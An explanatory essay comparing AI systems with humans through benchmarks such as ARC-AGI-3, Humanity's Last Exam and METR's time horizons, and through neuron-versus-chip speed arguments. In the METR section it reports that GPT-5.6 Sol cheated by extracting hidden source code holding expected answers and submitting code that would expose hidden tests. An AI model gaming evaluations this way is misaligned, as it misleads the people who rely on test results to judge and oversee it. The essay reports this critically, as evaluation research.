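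The definition also describes an unusual person, because a total of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area in the test, and many people with degrees would fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supports fixing the ten areas in advance, because developers then cannot pick the areas that suit their system, but notes that covering many areas is different from coping with new conditions. The scores in the table date from October 2025, and much newer models exist. People grade the tasks by hand and may disagree about the marks, so no leaderboard updates the total when a new model comes out.

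### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how people and machines handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of 135 small computer games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. The games are turn-based, so nothing happens until the player acts, and thinking time does not affect the score.

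To measure human performance, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. There, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with about ten people trying each one. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level at their first attempt. Otherwise, it sent the game back to its developer for changes. This is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games.

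That 100% does not describe a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, and the figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The 100% figure also follows from how the foundation chose the games, since it rejected or changed any that were too hard for people. It had no similar rule for removing games that were unusually hard for machines. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good at finding things that people can do and machines can't, but it cannot find things that only machines can do.

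The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with people. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for each level in the official scoring program:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *a* is the number of actions the machine took and *h* is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed that level. If an even number of people completed it, *h* is the higher of the two middle values. A machine that matches the baseline scores 100% for the level. One that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, although official runs stop at five times the baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Here is how a machine might score in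 a six-level game.

| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/21 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2/21 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/21 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4/21 | 19.0% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5/21 | 23.8% |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0% | 6/21 | 0% |
| **Game score** | | | | | **57.3%** |

The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it describes the more successful players. If only two people finished a game, the baseline for its last level is the higher of their two action counts on that level.

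The foundation has already changed the baseline once. Until April 2026, *h* was the number of actions taken by the second-best person. This made luck too important, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The switch to the median made the test easier. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person 14, a machine that took 20 would go from 25% to 49% without playing any better. The foundation estimated the overall effect at only half a percentage point, though machines scored close to zero at the time. It also released new versions of fifteen of the public games on the day of the switch. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparing scores from before and after mixes up changes in the system's quality, the test's content and the scoring rules.

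When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so the model can keep using them.

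| Harness | Best score | Cost of that run | Score with reasoning effort set to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 | 35.2% |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found in July that two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning and one to condense its history, tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the lower figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage had made the same mistake.

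Neither harness is clearly fairer for comparing models with people. Human players don't lose their train of thought after every move, which favours the adapter, but they had no notepad, and Astra could write notes even in the Standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, using the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions and the adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features designed for it.

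Astra has passed the human baseline on the foundation's chosen measure. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. However, the measure counts only actions in the game, so a machine can do any amount of reasoning between them without affecting its score. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

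*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, again with an adapter. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has no comparable human baseline. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025 because leading models were scoring over 90% on popular older tests. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects and have short answers that are easy to mark. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

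No single person could provide a baseline for such a test. Most people would get almost everything wrong, and a specialist would do well in one subject but badly in most of the others. The organisers could give each question to an expert in its field, but the combined score would describe a large group rather than a person. It would also be close to 100% almost automatically, because experts of the same kind wrote the answers.

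The machines' low starting scores were also partly artificial, because the organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The best models got less than 10% at first. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools, and later models have done better. Such a score is probably higher than any one person could manage without looking things up, but well below what the specialists could manage together. The same result can therefore be called superhuman or subhuman, depending on whether "human" means one person or the specialists as a group.

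### Strange intelligence

Even a very good test covers only some of what people can do. Anyone who claims that a machine has reached human-level intelligence in general also needs a way to weigh everything else. To do this, many people imagine a single scale with a mark for humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this mark is "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled".

The standard for human-level performance shifts because people tend to raise it once machines reach it. Chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, but lost that status after computers mastered it. ARC's designers raise the standard deliberately, calling the gap between AI and human ability a moving target and designing a new version of the test when machines catch up with the old one. This is defensible, because designers ought to replace a test that turns out to be solvable without the ability it was meant to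 detect. But they may end up looking only for tasks that machines still fail.

The standard is vague because nobody has settled how much each strength and weakness counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if someone divided mental work into types of task, weighted each type and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, another way of dividing and weighting the tasks, about as plausible, would give a very different number. For example, GPT-5's total of 57% becomes 79% or 44% with other weights.

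One argument that the human standard may be unprincipled is that apes could be the measure of general intelligence instead. Apes presumably have it too, despite being bad at human skills such as spelling. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories, reason poorly about abstract statements and quickly forget facts and skills. A test based on human abilities gives a lot of weight to what people happen to be good at. A dolphin would make the same mistake if it judged people by their ability to communicate through echolocation.

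Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions and that any single ranking is arbitrary. This goes a little too far. A system that did at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. A ranking is also less arbitrary if abilities rise and fall together, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many capabilities of AI systems were highly correlated with the amount of computing used to train them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much stronger for comparisons between machines and people, because each does better on some tasks.

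They call this mixture "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think like us. A strange intelligence can be superhuman in one area and worse than a child in another, or make a bizarre mistake in otherwise excellent work. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The nearest human equivalent would be a mathematician with severe amnesia, although that person would still remember childhood.

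Image-recognition programs provide another example. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and the program will then name the wrong object. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People have blind spots of their own, and nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A single absurd mistake therefore says little about a system's overall ability, and so does a single brilliant result. (Absurd mistakes still matter to anyone who has to rely on the system.)

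The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they are better than people at some things and much worse at others, such as counting. She uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. She observes that even after fixing all of the chatbots' weaknesses, engineers would have to dumb them down to reach strict AGI. A machine could thus go from savant system to superintelligence without ever resembling a person. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

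Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to drop the idea of AGI. They think people are specialists who feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computers beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and could also fill gaps where humans have no ability. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

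This is an improvement in one respect, because it no longer requires a machine to copy human weaknesses. But the definition still depends on people, because someone has to choose which humans a system must exceed and which tasks are important. Measuring how fast a system adapts also requires a set of new tasks, and the result depends on which ones the testers pick.

### Individuals and groups

People who take these tests usually work alone, but they rarely do difficult things alone in real life. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved to death in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. They had eaten nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it properly. Their intelligence could not replace the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over a long time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a network of people who learn from each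 other a "collective brain". On this view, much of what people admire as human intelligence belongs to groups and their languages, schools and libraries.

If that is right, comparing a machine with one person can mislead in two ways. A language model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so comparing it with an individual who has no books overstates its ability. One person is also too low a standard for some purposes. A machine better than any single engineer might still be unable to design an airliner, because no single engineer can design one.

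Comparisons with people can still be useful despite this objection, but a claim has to specify how many people it refers to. Bostrom already distinguishes a machine that matches one human from one that matches all of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly choose the individual as their standard. ARC-AGI-3 mixes individual and group standards, since its efficiency baseline comes from individual players while the claim that humans can solve every game depends on a group.

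### The case for the human standard

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to keep using people as the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add apes, but nobody seriously doubts that people qualify. An abstract definition such as Legg and Hutter's avoids favouring humans, but nobody can calculate the score it defines, whereas people can readily take a test. Human results also show that a task is possible. If several untrained people have finished a game in a few minutes, developers whose machine fails it cannot claim that the game is impossible.

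Calling people specialists may also underrate them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk say that the view Goldfeder and colleagues defend confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides have a point, because that tiny fraction still includes surgery, plumbing, quantum mechanics and chess, none of which existed when the human brain evolved. No other known animal has a similar range.

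The most practical argument for comparing machines with people is about work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people are paid for. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is reasonable here because people do these jobs now, and whether a machine can do them as well and as cheaply will affect wages, profits and power. Wages also provide a way to weight different jobs that testers did not invent to suit a theory, although wages are unfair in many ways and leave out unpaid work such as raising children.

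A standard based on work also has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that money is a poor sign of intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions and isn't intelligent. They distinguish AGI from "replacement AI", a machine that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Such a machine wouldn't have to think like a person or match people at anything nobody pays for. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the list of tasks keeps growing, so no one could test them all. Testers have to take a sample, and they need a way to compare a five-minute task with one that takes a week. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does this by timing how long skilled people take.

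## Human working time as a measure of machine ability

METR uses these human times to find the task length above which an AI system fails more often than it succeeds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds, and repairing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data to a new format, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

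To find these times, the researchers collected more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Contractors averaging about five years' experience did the longer tasks, and METR's own staff did those that take seconds. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Each AI system then tries every task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands on a computer, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

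The last step is to fit a curve for each system that predicts its chance of success from the human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- $t$ is the time a skilled person takes.
- $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon.
- $\beta$ (beta) sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
- $\sigma$ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

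The researchers choose the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the system's record. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is one half, whatever *β* is. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. Here is the curve for an imaginary system with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1.

| Time a skilled person takes | Predicted success |
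|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon at success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), which is 30 minutes for 80% in this example. With a flatter curve (*β* = 0.6), the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes.

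The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

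### Running time and cost

The horizon is calculated from a system's successes and failures and from how long the tasks take humans, so it does not measure how long the system can work alone or how much faster it is than a person. Two systems with the same successes and failures have the same horizon, even if one finishes a task in five minutes and the other in five hours, provided both stay within the test's limits.

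A system does not get a longer time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The horizon therefore concerns work with many serial steps, but it does not measure how quickly a machine completes them.

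METR reports that AI systems are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks that they complete successfully. It does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the way testers set it up. This speed advantage is far smaller than the factors of thousands or millions in popular claims about machine thought, and not all of it comes from faster processing. The systems often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they look fewer things up. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another, which a person who remembered it all would not have needed to do.

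The evidence on cost is better. Kwa and colleagues valued human work at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level engineer at Google. More than 80% of the machines' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have been paid for the same task. A two-hour task would cost about $287 for a person and usually less than $29 for a machine. But these figures leave out failed runs. If a machine succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, each success costs, on average, twice as much as a single run.

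Someone also has to check which runs succeeded. In a small experiment with real repairs to METR's own code, the maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to check each attempt. Some of the repairs took them only five minutes to make, so even an instant answer from a machine saves little time on those.

Heavy use can also be expensive. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. That is about twice a day's pay for the engineer in Kwa and colleagues' calculation. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, or about twenty days' pay. These sums do not compare people and machines on the same tasks, and the AI may do a great deal of work for each researcher. But they show that the low cost of each successful run in 2025 is a poor guide to a company's total bill.

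### Measured horizons

GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon doubled about every seven months over that period, possibly faster towards the end. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these later values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
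|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Even an 80% success rate may be too low for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

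The estimates for a model can also change while the model stays the same. METR originally gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, gives the first figure as 4 hours 50 minutes. METR (2026) then re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. After these revisions, the 50% figure for Opus 4.5 had barely changed, but the 80% figure had nearly doubled.

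The tests have too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models well. A good estimate needs some tasks that the system can do and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Its first confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, and Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

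OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others its submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. It calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
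|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as failures could underrate the model, which might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, but counting them as successes would credit it with work it had not done. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems.

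### Human time and difficulty

Wrong human times would make the horizon misleading even for a perfectly behaved machine. For 21 of the original tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no usable human times and relied on researchers' estimates. The forum essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that guesses are more common among the long tasks, which are also the scarcest. The horizons of the newest models depend most on these long tasks, where the data are weakest.

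Leaving out failed human attempts causes another error. If one contractor finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, the task counts as two hours long. People failed more than half the time on many of the longer tasks, so the recorded lengths are probably too short, which would make the machines' horizons too short as well.

Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the contractors and got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though they paid people to work for up to eight hours on a task. If taken at face value, this result would put o3 ahead of skilled professionals. The researchers consider the figure artificially low because the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they could earn money more easily. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a machine with a two-hour horizon does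 not necessarily match a person who has two hours to spend.

Familiarity with the work makes an even larger difference. In the experiment with METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The table shows three of the repairs and the average score the maintainers gave OpenAI's o1, where 1 means they could use the work unchanged.

| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | o1's average mark |
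|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, with changes still needed | 0 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

The first repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Overall, the contractors' times matched the models' results better than the maintainers' did, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. But neither group's times explain why o1 could fix the error but not add the comments. The contractors tended to lack knowledge of the tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code.

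Some tasks also take people longer for reasons that hardly affect a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

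A possible explanation comes from the recordings of people at work. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A language model reads a page of instructions very quickly, so a task that takes people longer only because its instructions are longer is not necessarily harder for the model.

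Fithian's result also supports a more general claim in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a thermometer. A straight line on a chart of time horizons shows that the horizon is doubling at a steady rate, but not that ability is growing by equal amounts, or even what that would mean.

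Tasks can also be difficult for reasons other than length. Kwa and colleagues gave the longer tasks a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with a point for each feature such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the machines' success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nobody has tested whether the relationship holds at those scores. If it does, the success rate for even the least messy paper would be about 46 percentage points lower than for a task of the same length and average messiness.

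### METR's case and the evidence from real work

Despite these problems, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates in Kwa and colleagues' data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives as a reason that AI systems often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. The measure can also put GPT-2 and o3 on one scale, whereas most tests are either impossible for the older model or trivial for the newer one.

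METR has more confidence in the rate of growth than in any single horizon. If every human time were double its correct value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a twofold error would shift the predicted date when AI could complete month-long tasks by only about seven months.

The defence fails if the error is larger for some task lengths than for others. The researchers found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs for which other people had estimated how long a human would take. Their contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, but the estimates for longer repairs were more accurate. Horizons on that test doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Much of the apparent speed may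 have come from estimates that were too low for easy tasks, which made the weaker models look worse than they were.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

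The chart is better known than these qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects this conclusion, saying that an eight-hour horizon would not be enough for a machine to automate all jobs. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic way to score success, and experienced staff know things that freelancers don't.

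The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that companies have published about their own work to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. At OpenAI, the success rate of AI systems working alone on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which AI succeeded half the time was therefore still a few hours at most, months after METR had estimated it at 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview.

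Naam's evidence is good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to a company's work, but METR's hours and OpenAI's may not be equivalent. OpenAI used estimates of human time. If those estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, two to four hours could correspond to between 10 and 72 hours for an outside contractor, based on the 5-to-18-fold difference at METR, which comes from only a handful of repairs. The kind of work also mattered a great deal. The systems succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

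METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depend on judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers found none of them useful.

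## Comparing the speed of neurons with the speed of chips

METR found that AI systems are typically several times faster than people at whole tasks. The factors of thousands or millions in popular claims come from comparing components, dividing a transistor's maximum switching rate by a neuron's maximum firing rate.

### The argument from switching rates

Bostrom gave a well-known version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He puts the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 hertz and the clock rate of a modern processor at about 2 gigahertz, which is about ten million times higher. (The clock is a regular signal that keeps the parts of a processor in step.)

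Bostrom concludes that the brain must do most of its work in parallel, because anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred serial steps, perhaps only a few dozen. He does not say that computers think ten million times faster than people. He also compares how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres per second at most, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. If a signal has to cross a system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be at most 60 centimetres across, but an optically connected computer could be 1,500 kilometres across.

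Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times a second. If the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, a transistor that switches a billion times a second could do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron produces. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a human.

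Both calculations use firing rates near the top of the range. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considers an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second more plausible. With that average, Bostrom's division would give between 2 billion and 20 billion instead of 10 million. But a firing rate measures how often a neuron fires, not how long one step of thinking takes. A neuron that seldom fires can still respond quickly when a signal arrives, so the lower average wouldn't make human thought any slower.

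### Erdil's calculation

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) makes the same kind of objection about chips. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, points out that no useful work finishes within one clock tick. Most of a language model's computing is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies large grids of numbers together. He gives these times for the A100, an NVIDIA AI chip.

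| Event | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick at 1.41 gigahertz | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reading from the nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Reading from the next cache | 142–248 nanoseconds | 200–350 |
| The quickest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | 100 microseconds | 141,000 |

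A typical large language model passes data through about 100 layers in order. Each layer needs at least two matrix multiplications in series, so one pass needs 200. At 100 microseconds each, these take 20 milliseconds. Since the model needs a pass for every token, it can produce about 50 serial tokens per second. The chip can serve many people during those 20 milliseconds, but this raises its throughput without giving anyone a faster answer. Erdil concludes that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than humans.

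The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication. If each multiplication took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could produce about 1,100 tokens per second. The slower speed applies to an operator who wants close to the full FLOP/s that the chip's maker advertises. An operator willing to leave much of the chip idle can get faster answers, but each one will cost more.

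Even in the slow version of the calculation, the chip performs many more serial steps per second than the brain. Two hundred multiplications in 20 milliseconds is 10,000 per second, compared with Bostrom's limit of about a hundred steps per second for the brain. If one multiplication is roughly comparable to one group of neurons passing signals to the next, the chip is about 100 times faster. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, it would be about 2,200 times faster. Nobody knows how many steps a language model needs to do the work of one step in a brain, so this comparison does not refute Erdil, but his figures do not show that brains and chips are equally fast either.

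### Why a token takes milliseconds

Matrix multiplications are not the only cause of delay. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how fast a model can run when the chip also has to fetch the model from memory. A model consists of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and in the simplest design the chip reads all of them for every token. The time per token on one chip is then the longer of the time for reading and the time for arithmetic:

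$$T = \max\left(\frac{S}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

- $S$ is the size of the model in bytes.
- $B$ is the number of bytes the chip can read per second.
- $N$ is the number of parameters.
- $b$ is the number of requests the chip handles at once.
- $C$ is the chip's speed in FLOP/s.

NVIDIA's H100 chip, the successor to the A100, reads up to 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's advertised speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. When the chip serves one person, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and it could serve about 300 people as quickly as one. Each would get about 47 tokens per second, which is close to Erdil's earlier figure but for a different reason.

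Dividing the model among several chips shortens the reading, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips must then exchange results after each multiplication, and the more chips there are, the longer this takes. Erdil's simplified formula for the time per token is:

$$T = 8Lt(\sqrt{n} - 1) + \frac{S}{nB}$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *t* is the time a message takes to travel between neighbouring chips (about one microsecond) and *n* is the number of chips. The formula gives these results for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers and two bytes per parameter, on H100s.

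| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading the model | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

Going from 26 chips to 100 makes the model slower, and adding even more chips of the same kind would not help. Erdil finds that for large models, communication delay matters more than memory speed. The time per token also grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Google's best times for three versions of its PaLM model fit this rule well. They were 4 milliseconds for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion.

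Serial speed has improved far more slowly than throughput. In a fuller version of his model, Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B could reach at most 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. This is a 45% gain over two generations of chips, while peak arithmetic speed rose about tenfold, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The claim that silicon's speed advantage over the brain doubles every two years fits the growth in arithmetic speed much better than the growth in serial speed.

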